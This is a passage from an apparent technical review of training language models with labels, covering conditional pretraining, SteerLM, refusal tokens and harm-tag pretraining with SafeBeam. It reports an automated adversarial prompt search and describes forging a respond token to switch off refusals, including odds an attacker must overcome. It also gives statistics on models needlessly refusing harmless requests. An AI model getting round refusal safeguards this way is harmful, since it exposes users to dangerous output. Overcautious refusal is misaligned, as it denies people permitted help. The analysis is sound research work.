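1. The search starts from a pool of prompts. For toxicity these came from a public set of difficult prompts, and for the other tasks the researchers wrote them by hand.
2. The target model answers each prompt 512 times, and the scorer grades the answers.
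3. Software draws four prompts from the pool, favouring those that produced the worst answers, and shows them to InstructGPT as examples.
4. InstructGPT writes 20 new prompts, which join the pool, and the next round begins.

The search ran for ten rounds and was repeated ten times for each model and task. For the conditionally trained models, a "good" token came before every prompt. InstructGPT's instructions did not mention the tokens, so it searched for ordinary text that would overcome the "good" token and did not try to forge a token.

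Averaged over the pool, conditional training scored up to ten times better than ordinary training on toxicity and personal data, even after the tenth round. Unlikelihood training did much better than conditional training on toxic prompts, but worst of all the methods on personal data. Every method's scores got worse with each round without clearly levelling off, so a longer search would probably have found worse behaviour.

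The most damaging individual prompts give a less favourable picture.

| Task | Score on the worst prompt found, ordinary training | Score on the worst prompt found, conditional training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal data | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Code style | 0.41 | 0.71 |

The label still helped a lot with toxicity. For personal data, the worst prompt was a row of near-identical email addresses, and the conditionally trained model leaked more on it than the ordinary model did on its own worst prompt. The code-style result is harder to interpret because the scorer graded the prompt together with the answer, and the worst prompt was a badly formatted line of ten assignments. All these results are noisy because they are single extremes from separate searches. But an attacker needs only one prompt that works, and the labels did not lower the worst-case score on two of the three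 tasks.

The "good" token probably works less well when an attacker's prompt follows it with an insult. In training, sentences that opened with an insult would almost never have carried that token, so the model has hardly seen the combination. Its training doesn't determine whether it will continue in keeping with the token or the insult.

### Labels from the start or only at the end

The usual alternative is to pretrain normally and use feedback afterwards. Korbak and colleagues imitated this by switching ordinary models to each of the five feedback objectives at 50% or 90% of the way through training. All the models trained on the same total amount of text.

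For personal data, the model with labels throughout finished with a score of 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for the model with labels for the last 1.6 billion tokens and 0.0023 for the one with labels for the last 330 million. The models differed more in their resistance to attack. After one round of the search, a model that had labels only in fine-tuning was as bad as the fully labelled model was after ten.

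The comparison favored fine-tuning in one way, because real fine-tuning runs used far less than 10% of the training budget. But it also put fine-tuning at a disadvantage, because the late models had to learn two new vocabulary items. This set them back for about 100 million tokens, almost a third of the shorter run. A developer could avoid some of this setback by reserving the tokens in advance or using ordinary words as labels.

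By the definition used here, training with labels throughout is one stage, and ordinary training followed by training with labels is two. The experiment is decent evidence that the single stage works better for these tasks and this size of model. It does not show that labels can replace RLHF. Korbak and colleagues tried fine-tuning with reinforcement learning but left those runs out because they could not get results competitive with the other kind of fine-tuning. They may have tuned the reinforcement learning badly, which is easy to do. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak claims an advantage only over feedback used in supervised fine-tuning, and describes methods of this kind as complementary to RLHF.

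The tasks were also much narrower than what preference training now covers. All three scorers detect something to avoid, and a model can avoid it without being useful. None of the models learned to answer questions or follow instructions, so a developer who wanted an assistant would still need at least supervised fine-tuning.

Labelling requires extra computation. When Korbak and colleagues presented the work on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that labelling a whole corpus and training from scratch looks far more expensive than fine-tuning, and suggested testing the scorer with fine-tuning first. A reply pointed out that developers can reuse the labels in many training runs. Labelling also takes less computation relative to training as the trained model grows. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about three times as much computation per parameter and token as reading does.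 Detoxify's classifier was as large as the model in the experiment, so labelling would have taken roughly a third as much computation as training. For a model a hundred times larger, producing the same labels would take about a third of 1% as much computation as training.

### Toxicity labels in larger models

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at Nvidia (2023) tested a similar idea on larger models, with 357 million to 8.3 billion parameters, in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. They wrote the label in plain English, for example "This is a non-toxic post." They labelled only the samples that Perspective, an online toxicity classifier, rated as clearly toxic or clearly non-toxic. About 31% of the training samples had a non-toxic label, under 4% had a toxic one, and the rest had none.

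Each model continued about 100,000 prompts 25 times each, and toxicity was measured as the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. With the non-toxic label in front of the prompt, this share was 61% lower than with ordinary training, averaged over four smaller models. Filtering out the toxic samples and replacing them with clean ones reduced it by only 17%. At 8.3 billion parameters the reductions were 69.5% and 19.6%, so the advantage of labels did not shrink with size. Most of the benefit disappeared when the operator left the label out, so labelled training made the model easier to steer but not much less toxic by default.

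Coarse labels worked better here. In one small model, labels with only two possible values cut the rate by 36%, while labels giving the classifier's score to two decimal places cut it by just 7%. Two-digit scores may divide the text too finely for a model to learn what each value means for its writing, but one small model is weak evidence. Fan and colleagues later found that finer quality scores sped up learning more than coarse ones.

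One argument for keeping toxic text is that a model which never sees abuse cannot recognise it. Prabhumoye and colleagues found that deleting toxic documents without replacing them made the model 8% worse at detecting social bias. But when they replaced toxic samples with clean ones, detection improved by 2.5%, slightly more than with labels. The harm from deletion may therefore come partly from losing data and less from losing abuse in particular, though the comparison isn't clean because the two filters worked on different units of text.

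As they point out, the toxic label works too.

Google adopted toxicity labels for PaLM 2, a large language model it released in 2023, so the idea moved quickly from very small research models to a commercial one. According to Synced (2023), a technology news site, PaLM 2 has control tokens that let the operator adjust toxicity when the model generates text. Korbak and colleagues cite PaLM 2 as follow-up work that got good results with control tokens on only a fraction of the pretraining data, so a developer evidently does not need to label everything.

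### Written feedback as the label

The labels "good" and "bad" don't record why a text is good or bad. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* that reducing feedback to a number discards much of its content. They train a model on responses paired with written feedback, so that it learns to write responses that would receive a given comment. They then add an online stage in which the model generates responses conditioned on positive feedback, so the method has more than one training stage.

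*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds written feedback to pretraining. A judge model scores each document from 1 to 5 on writing style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency, then gives an overall score and a critique of one or two sentences. Software puts either the critique or one of five labels, from "low" to "high", in front of the document, and the model trains on both the feedback and the document. The aim is to improve ability, mainly in maths and code, not to prevent harm.

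In the cleanest experiment, they trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 106 billion tokens, labelling only two collections of maths and code. Its average over eight benchmarks was 48.7, up from 43.1 with ordinary training. In a second experiment, they first trained a model normally on 95 billion tokens, then on the same labelled mixture, and the average rose from 46.8 to 53.1. They estimate that ordinary training can take up to 2.8 times as much computation to reach the same performance, even after counting the computation used to run the judge.

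The second experiment also shows what each label does.

| Label in the prompt | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (competition maths) | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 52.1 | 46.8 |
| Low | 21.2 | 36.3 | 38.4 | 61.5 | 46.6 |
| Medium-low | 32.4 | 43.5 | 46.5 | 61.5 | 50.4 |
| Medium | 39.9 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 61.3 | 52.2 |
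| Medium-high | 41.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 59.9 | 53.1 |
| High | 43.9 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 59.4 | 51.7 |

Without a label, the model did no better than one with ordinary training. "High" was often not the best label, and on MBPP no label did better than "low". Cui and colleagues think the judge's criteria suit prose better than programs. In a related experiment on code alone, only about 3.5% of the documents received the top score, and a model given the "high" label wrote longer programs that more often relied on libraries missing from the test environment.

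Another possible reason why even "low" helped with MBPP is that it worked partly as a source label, like the web addresses in MeCo. Only the two maths and code collections carried labels, so any label marked a document as coming from one of them.

The operator therefore has to find the right label by trial, and Cui and colleagues chose theirs by its scores on the benchmarks they report. They gave the ordinary model the same choice of labels, which makes the comparison fairer. Several labels beat it comfortably, so the selection probably doesn't explain the main result. For the MBPP scores in the table, they also changed the prompts to supply the function name, because labelled models tended to write more descriptive names than the tests used. With the original prompts, the "high" label reduced the score from 49.6 to 21.8.

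Critiques raised the average further, to 55.7. Almost all of the gain came from GSM8K, which rose by 18.3 points. On the other seven benchmarks, critiques beat the five labels by an average of only 0.4 points, although the search covered 50 critiques and five labels. Part of the effect also does not need labelled training, since putting the best critique in front of the ordinary model's prompts raised its HumanEval score from 37.2 to 46.0.

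Cui and colleagues experimented on models trained on up to 18 trillion tokens. Almost all of those tokens came from ordinary training that other developers at Nvidia had already done on a 12-billion-parameter model. The labelled training added at most 34 billion tokens of maths or code, about 0.2% of the total.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 12 trillion tokens | 82.9 | 56.7 | 43.8 | 49.1 |
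| Then ordinary training on maths or code | 77.9 | 60.0 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| Then labelled training on maths or code | 84.2 | 66.9 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| After 18 trillion tokens | 92.1 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 59.6 |
| Then ordinary training on maths or code | 78.3 | 66.1 | 59.7 | 60.0 |
| Then labelled training on maths or code | 87.5 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 55.3 |

Training with labels beat ordinary training in seven of the eight comparisons. But extra maths training made the more heavily trained model worse at maths, with or without labels, and the labels only made the decline smaller.

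Cui and colleagues also tested removing lower-scoring documents from a maths collection so small that the model had to train on it several times. Training on only the top-scoring documents eventually lowered the model's scores, apparently because it overfitted to them, while including lower-scoring documents with their labels helped throughout. This supports keeping mediocre text when good text is scarce, but it provides little evidence about abusive text, which the judge was not set up to detect.

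Their method "unifies" training stages in that the same kind of label works in each, but it doesn't remove any of them. The models still went through pretraining, further pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, where the label moved to the system message, the block of instructions that a developer places before a conversation. After fine-tuning, the labelled models led by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average, depending on the data, or 2.4 with more careful scoring of the examples. The lead before fine-tuning was about six points. The two sets of tests used different benchmarks, so these figures are not directly comparable, but fine-tuning may well have removed much of the benefit. Cui and colleagues did not combine the labels with preference training or test them against hostile prompts.

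## Quality scores as labels in fine-tuning: SteerLM

SteerLM, a method from researchers at Nvidia, adds labels during supervised fine-tuning instead of pretraining. The labels are scores for qualities such as helpfulness and humour. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) presented the method as an alternative to RLHF.

The SteerLM paper criticizes RLHF for being difficult to set up and for reducing people's preferences to a single number that users can't adjust afterwards. Plain supervised fine-tuning is much easier, but the model learns to imitate poor responses as faithfully as good ones.

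### Four steps

1. Train a predictor. Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, comes with volunteers' ratings of each response. Dong and colleagues kept seven of the 13 rated qualities, put them on a scale from 0 to 9, and trained a language model to write the scores after reading a prompt and a response.
2. Label the data. The predictor scores every response in the fine-tuning data, which included Open Assistant's 48,800 conversations and 348,600 more from HH-RLHF, a preference dataset without such ratings. Its scores also replace the volunteers' own, which evens out differences between strict and lenient raters.
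3. Fine-tune the main model. Starting from a base model, this is conditional training on each response given the prompt and the scores. The loss covers only the response.
4. Optionally, repeat on the model's own samples. The model answers the training prompts with quality set to 9, the predictor scores the answers, and the model trains on them with the scores they actually received.

Suppose a user asks for a good way to spend a day, and the response in the data is a flirtatious joke. The predictor might give it this label:

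`quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:5,not_appropriate:0`

The label goes between the user's message and the response. In a longer conversation, each response has its own label, so the operator can change the scores partway through.

### Changing a score

When the model is in use, the operator writes the string of scores. By default, Dong and colleagues set quality and helpfulness to 9 and everything else to 0. With humour at 3 or below, their model answered the question about spending a day with a long list of activities. At 6 it added a quip about brushing your teeth, and at 9 it replied with a chat-up line. Raising a score doesn't always change the output gradually. When the user asked for a joke, the model told one at 9 but said it didn't know any at 6 or lower.

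The SteerLM paper also varies the toxicity label on 100 opening messages from a collection of attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The model's answers averaged 0.063 on Perspective, a toxicity classifier, when the label was set to 0, and 0.104 when it was set to 9. ChatGPT-3.5's answers to the same messages averaged 0.066.

This is the closest the SteerLM work came to an adversarial test, but the test is weak. Nobody wrote the messages to defeat the scores, and Perspective measures offensive wording, so polite instructions for a crime could pass. Dong and colleagues acknowledged that malicious users might turn toxicity up, and suggested letting users control only some of the scores. For a later 70-billion-parameter release, Nvidia listed creativity, complexity and verbosity as the qualities users could control.

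### The first comparisons with RLHF

Dong and colleagues tested a 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model on the 80-question Vicuna benchmark, with GPT-4 as the judge. It earned 104.2% of ChatGPT-3.5's total score. An open 30-billion-parameter RLHF model earned 94.2%, and the same model with only supervised fine-tuning earned 93.2%. Twelve volunteers compared the three best models and also ranked SteerLM first. Its estimated win rate over ChatGPT-3.5 was 59%, but the margins of error overlapped.

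These results don't isolate the effect of the training method, because the RLHF models came from other groups and had different base models and data. SteerLM's answers were also about 60% longer than ChatGPT-3.5's, and GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher.

Fine-tuning on all of Open Assistant without labels reached 79.7% of ChatGPT-3.5's score. Adding the volunteers' ratings as labels raised this to 96.2%, and keeping only the 3,400 samples with the top quality rating raised it to 98.1%. Using the predictor's scores raised it to 102.7%. The extra data then added 1.0 points, and the optional fourth step added 0.5. Labels clearly helped, but part of the jump from 79.7% probably came from the model no longer imitating bad responses by default, which a developer can also achieve by filtering them out.

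Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected better ratings for *HelpSteer*. About 200 annotators scored 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The team then applied SteerLM to Llama 2 70B, with a 13-billion-parameter predictor, and dropped the fourth step because it helped so little. Their main test, MT Bench, has 80 two-part questions, and GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10.

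| Llama 2 70B with | MT Bench | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | 7.54 | 0.5613 |
| SteerLM without the HelpSteer attributes | 6.90 | 0.5393 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no labels | 6.29 | 0.4930 |
| RLHF on HH-RLHF | 7.21 | 0.5042 |
| DPO on HH-RLHF | 6.94 | 0.5021 |
| DPO on Open Assistant | 6.98 | 0.5022 |
| Meta's own chat training | 6.86 | 0.5280 |

SteerLM came first on both tests, and the RLHF model needed five times as much computation. Human judges preferred SteerLM to the RLHF model 62.9% of the time. But only SteerLM was trained with the new ratings. Without the HelpSteer attributes, it scored 6.90 on MT Bench, just below the 6.98 of DPO on Open Assistant, although it still led on TruthfulQA. Much of its advantage on MT Bench may therefore come from the data.

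Some scores had more effect than others. Raising the verbosity score increased the average response length from 422 to 1,125 characters, while raising the complexity score increased the reading level only from US school grade 8.5 to 9.1.

### Making the response match the scores

SteerLM's main fine-tuning run uses responses that already have scores, without testing whether the model's own responses to a given label would earn those scores. This wouldn't matter with unlimited data in the right proportions, because conditional training would learn the correct distribution. But a model trained on real data can still write a mediocre answer when given "helpfulness:4". The optional fourth step labels such answers with their true scores, but it doesn't directly train the model to achieve the requested scores.

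Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, designed SteerLM 2.0 to correct this. They began by writing down what the model ought to do, using Bayes' rule:

P(response | prompt, scores) ∝ P(scores | prompt, response) × P(response | prompt)

The predictor supplies the first factor, and a model fine-tuned without labels supplies the second. Training then moves the SteerLM model towards this target.

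1. The original SteerLM model writes ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts, under the desired scores.
2. Each response gets a weight, which is the product above divided by the probability that the original SteerLM model gave the response. The division corrects for how often that model produces it.
3. Software scales the ten weights so that they add up to 1. These are the target shares.
4. Training raises the probability of responses whose target share exceeds their current share, and lowers the others. At the start every current share is one tenth.
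5. The updated model writes new responses for a second round.

This brings back much of what SteerLM was designed to avoid. The model again writes responses, a second model grades them, and training favours the better ones, as in reinforcement learning. The main difference from the usual set-up is that sampling happens before each round.

Wang and colleagues also trained SteerLM 2.0 on only one combination of scores, with helpfulness, correctness and coherence at 4 and the other two attributes at 2. This was reasonable because they wanted a good default model, but users who request a different combination get no direct benefit from the correction.

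The results allow a fairer comparison than the earlier ones because every method started from the Llama 3 70B base model, and all except supervised fine-tuning without labels used the new HelpSteer2 ratings, which cover 21,362 responses. PPO is the reinforcement-learning algorithm most often associated with RLHF.

| Method | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
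| Supervised fine-tuning, no labels | 7.96 | 0.6025 | 32.87 | 39.6 |
| DPO, repeated | 8.09 | 0.6328 | 29.17 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.5629 | 33.17 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.5919 | 31.10 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, two rounds | 8.28 | 0.5913 | 29.93 | 39.1 |

SteerLM 2.0 scored highest on MT Bench. Wang and colleagues think that training on ten similar responses to one prompt teaches the model to satisfy several requirements at once, which helps on MT Bench. But they also used MT Bench to help choose which version of each model to keep. On the other three tests, both kinds of SteerLM scored slightly below fine-tuning without labels. Many of these gaps are within the margin of error, so I read the table as a rough tie, with the best method varying by benchmark.

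None of the four benchmarks measures whether responses match their requested scores, so the table can't show whether SteerLM 2.0 fixed the problem that motivated it.

### Numbers or words

In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) argue that words make better labels than numbers. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on its own answers, labeled with phrases such as "Harmless and very helpful". For comparison, they built a version of SteerLM that expressed the same label as "harmful:0,helpful:2".

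Both models went through up to 20 rounds. In each round, the model answered 2,048 prompts, GPT-3.5 sorted the answers into four categories, and the model trained on a selection of them. With word labels, the number of harmless and very helpful answers rose by 49% and the number of harmful answers fell by 50%. With numeric labels, neither of the two helpful categories improved on the starting model. Harmful answers became rarer, but partly because the model refused questions or gave unrelated replies.

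The numeric model also drifted far from where it started, reaching a very high perplexity, while the model with worded labels stayed close. When a user wanted to fill a sister's shampoo bottle with something as a prank, the numeric model repeatedly insisted that the sister was not a living person. (The other model's answer was coherent but no more useful.)

This version of SteerLM was rather different from Nvidia's. Dong and colleagues trained a predictor on human ratings, used it to label a large set of existing responses, and fine-tuned once, with at most one further round on the model's own samples. Abadal Lloret and colleagues graded with GPT-3.5, used two attributes instead of seven, and repeatedly trained a much smaller model on small batches of its own output, which can let errors build up. Their experiment is decent evidence that words work better than numbers in this kind of repeated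 training, but weak evidence that the original method is unstable.

They also compared worded labels with PPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, the two methods won equally often, and the labelled model had trained on 19,000 prompts instead of 116,000. On toxicity, they report a 62% reduction relative to PPO, from 0.218 to 0.082. That figure is probably too generous, because the PPO score came from an earlier paper and Perspective, the tool that scores toxicity, had changed since then. When they rescored another older model with the current version, its toxicity score fell from 0.196 to 0.148 without any retraining.

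### Asking for an unusual combination

Seven attributes with ten levels each allow ten million different labels, but the original fine-tuning data had about 400,000 conversations, so most labels never occur in training. The model has to generalize from the individual scores to unfamiliar combinations, which Ficler and Goldberg's model did fairly well with film reviews.

This is harder when two attributes are strongly correlated, as correctness and helpfulness are in HelpSteer2 (0.94). Hardly any responses there are helpful but wrong, so the model has little data from which to learn the difference between the two scores, and a request for high helpfulness with low correctness could produce unpredictable results.

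The SteerLM papers did not measure how well the model follows unusual combinations of scores, but their default settings give some indication. The first HelpSteer model ran with all five of its main attributes set to 4, although 4 was about three standard deviations above the annotators' average complexity score of 1.44. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues found that setting complexity and verbosity to 2 gave better responses than setting them to 4. They attribute this to the new dataset's longer and more complex responses, which meant that a given score corresponded to a longer or more complex response than before. The lower setting may also have worked better because 2 is close to the average for both attributes, so the model would have had more examples to learn from.

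Later training steps only partly address the problem. The original fourth step picks evenly from the high-quality combinations that occur in the data, so the model gets extra training on the rare ones but none on the missing ones. In SteerLM 2.0, the target shares always add up to 1, so training would favour the least bad of the ten responses even if all of them missed the request badly.

*Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (2024) avoids some of this with a different kind of label. The user gives a direction instead of target scores, for example more helpfulness and less verbosity in a ratio of 0.8 to 0.6. This specifies a trade-off, so the user doesn't have to guess which exact scores a good response could achieve.

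### Counting the stages

| Recipe | Training stages | Work outside the main model's training |
|---|---|---|
| Classic RLHF | 3 | Reward model |
| SteerLM, first three steps | 2 | Predictor, labelling |
| SteerLM with the optional fourth step | 3 | Predictor, labelling, one round of sampling and scoring |
| SteerLM 2.0 with two rounds | 4 | Predictor, labelling, separate unlabelled model, two rounds of sampling and scoring |

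In its shortest form, SteerLM saves a stage because it drops reinforcement learning and uses labelled fine-tuning in place of ordinary SFT. The predictor does much the same job as RLHF's reward model, so the labelling pass is the only extra work. SteerLM 2.0 adds more stages than this saves, because Nvidia's instructions require both an ordinary fine-tuned model and a finished SteerLM model before training can start.

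Dong and colleagues also expected human ratings to cost about a tenth as much as RLHF's comparisons, because annotators rate each response once instead of comparing it with several others. That estimate now looks optimistic. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues needed an average of 3.4 annotators per response and discarded about half of all annotations, because early raters often disagreed about what a score meant.

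### Use since 2024

SteerLM is now mainly a documented option and a point of comparison. *OpenRLHF* (2024), a software framework for preference training, supports this kind of fine-tuning and gives SteerLM as its example. Nvidia still described the method in version 25.02 of its guide, but its documentation also credits RLHF with most of the best chat models. *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses a SteerLM-style model as a baseline. HelpSteer2 still seems to be the most direct comparison of SteerLM with DPO and RLHF, and its base model dates from 2024.

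Other methods now also let users set their own trade-offs. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes methods that put the desired rewards in the prompt, as SteerLM does, from newer ones that feed them into the network's parameters, for instance in its attention layers. *One Model for All* (2026) claims to serve a range of user preferences with "one training run", but this counts only the run that teaches preferences, not pretraining.

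## Warning tokens the model writes itself: refusal tokens and harm tags

In SteerLM, the operator chooses the label. A model can also write the label itself, based on the text so far, and software can then act on it. Two methods use such labels to reduce harmful answers. A refusal token starts every response and marks it as a refusal or an answer. Harm tags can appear anywhere in dangerous text, and software steers away from continuations where the model predicts one.

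A prompt can influence such a label, but the operator gets a number to inspect and adjust.

### Refusal tokens

Developers usually teach a chat model to refuse by adding refusals to its fine-tuning data. If the model then refuses too often or too rarely, they change the proportion of refusals and train again. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) proposed a control that works after training.

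*Refusal Tokens: A Simple Way to Calibrate Refusals in Large Language Models* put a refuse token before every refusal in the data and a respond token before every other response, then ran ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the base Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Most of the data came from UltraChat, a general conversation dataset. About 10,000 refusals came from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should turn down for one of five reasons. The request may be unsafe, be incomplete or rest on a false premise, have no definite answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. CoCoNot also supplied about 1,000 acceptable requests that resemble ones to refuse.

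When a request arrives, the model gives the refuse token some probability of being the first token of the response. The operator sets a threshold between 0 and 1. If the probability is above the threshold, the software writes the refuse token. Otherwise it writes the respond token. The model then continues from whichever token was written. In one example, a user asked when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". The model replied that the author was H. G. Wells when the threshold was low, but said that Orwell wrote the book in 1952 when it was high.

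A small example with invented probabilities shows the trade-off.

| Invented request | Right action | Probability of the refuse token | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pasta recipe | Answer | 0.02 | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| How to kill a Python process | Answer | 0.45 | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| When Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man" | Refuse | 0.40 | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
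| Tomorrow's share prices | Refuse | 0.80 | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |
| How to build a pipe bomb | Refuse | 0.97 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

At a threshold of 0.1, the model refuses everything it should, but also a harmless question about Python. At 0.5, it refuses nothing needlessly, but answers the Orwell question with an invented date. No threshold gets all five right, because the Python question scores higher than the Orwell one. Changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, and reducing both requires better training.

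### Refusal and error rates

Jain and colleagues tested their models on 1,000 requests that call for a refusal and 379 similar requests that call for an answer. A larger Llama model judged whether each response was a refusal, and it agreed with human labels about 91% of the time. The F1 score in the table, which runs from 0 to 1, rises when a model refuses more of the requests it should refuse and falls when it refuses more of those it should answer. These results use ordinary sampling, without a threshold.

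| Fine-tuning data | F1 | Unsafe requests refused | Near misses refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat only | 0.644 | 55.2% | 1.3% |
| With refusals | 0.900 | 99.2% | 31.8% |
| With refusals and refuse/respond tokens | 0.914 | 99.5% | 32.9% |
| With refusals and near misses | 0.918 | 99.2% | 18.2% |
| With refusals, near misses and refuse/respond tokens | 0.940 | 99.5% | 13.3% |
| With refusals, near misses and a token for each category | 0.935 | 99.2% | 11.6% |

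The near misses reduced needless refusals more than the tokens did. They cut the rate from 31.8% to 18.2%, and the tokens then cut it to 13.3%. Without near misses in the training data, the tokens slightly raised the rate. The tokens also helped less on a Mistral model, where F1 rose only from 0.936 to 0.939 and needless refusals rose from 12.1% to 14.5%.

Near misses matter because refusals tend to spread to unrelated requests. When Jain and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions about current or future events, it also began to refuse about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. Adding an equal number of answerable questions about dated events prevented this.

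The threshold T allows control over refusals that the training data alone does not. With a single refuse token, lowering T to 0.1 increased refusals in all five categories but raised needless refusals from 13.3% to 22.8%. Separate tokens for each category allow finer adjustment. Across the models that Jain and colleagues trained, refusal rates tended to be lowest for requests that treat the model as a person and for questions without a definite answer, so they lowered the threshold to 0.1 for those two tokens only. Refusals rose from 85.2% to 90.1% in the first category and from 85.6% to 93.6% in the second, while needless refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. F1 rose from 0.935 to 0.946. They chose 0.1 after trying several values on the same questions they used for the final test, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

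Refusal categories can overlap, which limits how independently an operator can adjust them. Blocking one category's token mostly reduced refusals in that category without affecting the others. The exception was requests that treat the model as a person. Many of these ask for stock tips or similar advice, which a model can also refuse as unsafe or because it lacks current information, so when one token was blocked, the model used another.

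### When the token and the answer disagree

A refuse token makes a refusal very likely but doesn't guarantee it. In the CoCoNot test, the judge found an answer after 29 of 1,048 refuse tokens (2.8%) and a refusal after 46 of 323 respond tokens (14.2%). Some of these disagreements are harmless. When asked for its opinion on climate change, a model wrote the refuse token for personal questions, said it had no opinions, and then summarised the scientific consensus. The judge counted this sensible response as an answer.

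The tokens made the model more consistent. Over five attempts at each request, the model with tokens gave the same kind of response every time for 87% of requests, compared with 81% for the model without them.

The probability of the refuse token is also an unreliable estimate of how often the model will refuse. Jain and colleagues found an average gap of 0.27 between the predicted and actual refusal rates, and rescaling the probabilities reduced it to 0.23. An operator who sets the threshold T to 0.1 therefore can't assume that the model will refuse whenever a refusal is at least 10% likely to be right. The operator has to try several thresholds on realistic requests and count the errors.

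### What an attacker could do to a refusal token

Jain and colleagues assume that users are not malicious and did not test adversarial prompts. They do describe an obvious attack, in which the user types the respond token at the end of a request or at the start of the model's response. They say users of a hosted model should have no access to the token. This is reasonable, but it doesn't protect a model that people download and run themselves.

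Another of their tests suggests what effect a forged token would have. It used XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones. The model refused 90.5% of the unsafe prompts when the refuse token was available, and 63.5% when the software always wrote the respond token instead. Much of the model's tendency to refuse therefore doesn't depend on the token, which is good for safety but means that the operator can't completely switch refusals off.

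| Model | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal tokens | 17.2% | 89.0% |
| Refuse/respond tokens | 16.4% | 90.5% |
| Refuse/respond tokens, refusal blocked | 5.6% | 63.5% |
| Category tokens | 12.0% | 88.5% |
| Category tokens, refusal blocked | 6.8% | 72.5% |

An attacker without the token can still choose words that make the refuse token less likely. A lower threshold makes this harder. In the invented request for a pipe bomb, the refuse token has a probability of 0.97, or odds of about 32 to 1. The attacker has to reduce those odds by a factor of 32 to get below a threshold of 0.5, and by a factor of about 290 to get below 0.1, where the odds are 1 to 9. But a lower threshold also causes more needless refusals, and an optimised prompt might well get below it anyway.

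### Harm tags in pretraining

The model writes a refusal token before it starts a response, so the token can't warn of an answer that begins harmlessly and later turns harmful. The token applies to the response as a whole. *Safety Pretraining* uses a tag that the model can write at any point, and introduces it much earlier in training.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Pretraining* that training after pretraining hides harmful behaviour without removing it. A fine-tuned model may refuse to repeat something dangerous it learned in pretraining, but a clever prompt or unrelated further training can still make the model repeat it. They therefore changed the pretraining data of a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

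They first scored web text for danger from 0 to 5, using a language model and a smaller classifier and keeping the higher score. They then made several changes.

- A language model rewrote text with scores of 1 to 3 to add context and explain the risks. A web page about a postcard of a lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
- Text with scores of 4 or 5 became the basis for conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and gives its reasons.
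- Software turned those conversations into articles about why the behaviour is wrong, which Maini and colleagues call moral education.
- In text identified as unsafe, software inserted a reserved token meaning "potentially unsafe content" at randomly chosen positions, equal to 5% of the length. The token never appeared in safe text.

Korbak and colleagues placed a label before each sentence, so that an operator could ask for the good kind. A harm tag works as an alarm instead. The model learns to predict it like any other token, and it comes up about once every 20 tokens in unsafe text and never in safe text. A model that learned this perfectly would give the tag a probability of roughly

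p(tag comes next | text so far) ≈ 0.05 × p(text is unsafe | text so far)

If the text so far is 80% likely to be unsafe, the tag has a probability of about 0.04. Software can read the tag's probability at every step without writing the tag.

The number is harder to interpret in a long text, because the absence of tags is evidence that the text is safe. An unsafe passage of 100 tokens has only about a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of containing no tag, so after 100 untagged tokens a perfect predictor would lower its odds that the text is unsafe by a factor of about 170. But text from a user never contains tags, even when it is harmful. It is unclear whether a real model learns this pattern, but if it does, an alarm that goes off at a fixed probability could become less sensitive as a conversation gets longer.

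Maini and colleagues also tried inserting the tag at 3% and 10% of positions. The 5% version had the lowest attack success rate.

### SafeBeam step by step

SafeBeam is the search method that uses the harm tag. It modifies beam search, a standard way of generating text that keeps several partial responses, called beams, and extends them in parallel.

1. The software starts with the user's prompt. At each later step it has k partial responses.
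2. For each partial response, it takes the N most probable next tokens and creates N longer candidates.
3. It runs the model on each candidate and reads the probability that the harm tag would come next.
4. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
5. From the remaining half, it keeps the k candidates with the highest overall probability as text, and returns to step 2.
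6. At the end, it outputs the most probable response that is left.

Suppose a user asks how to get into a locked car, and the software is keeping two partial responses, "You should" and "First find". It extends each with three possible words. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Candidate | Probability of the text | Probability that the tag comes next | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| You should call | 0.25 | 0.001 | Kept |
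| You should check | 0.05 | 0.002 | Passes the filter but is less probable than the two kept |
| First find your | 0.08 | 0.004 | Kept |
| First find something | 0.06 | 0.012 | Discarded by the filter |
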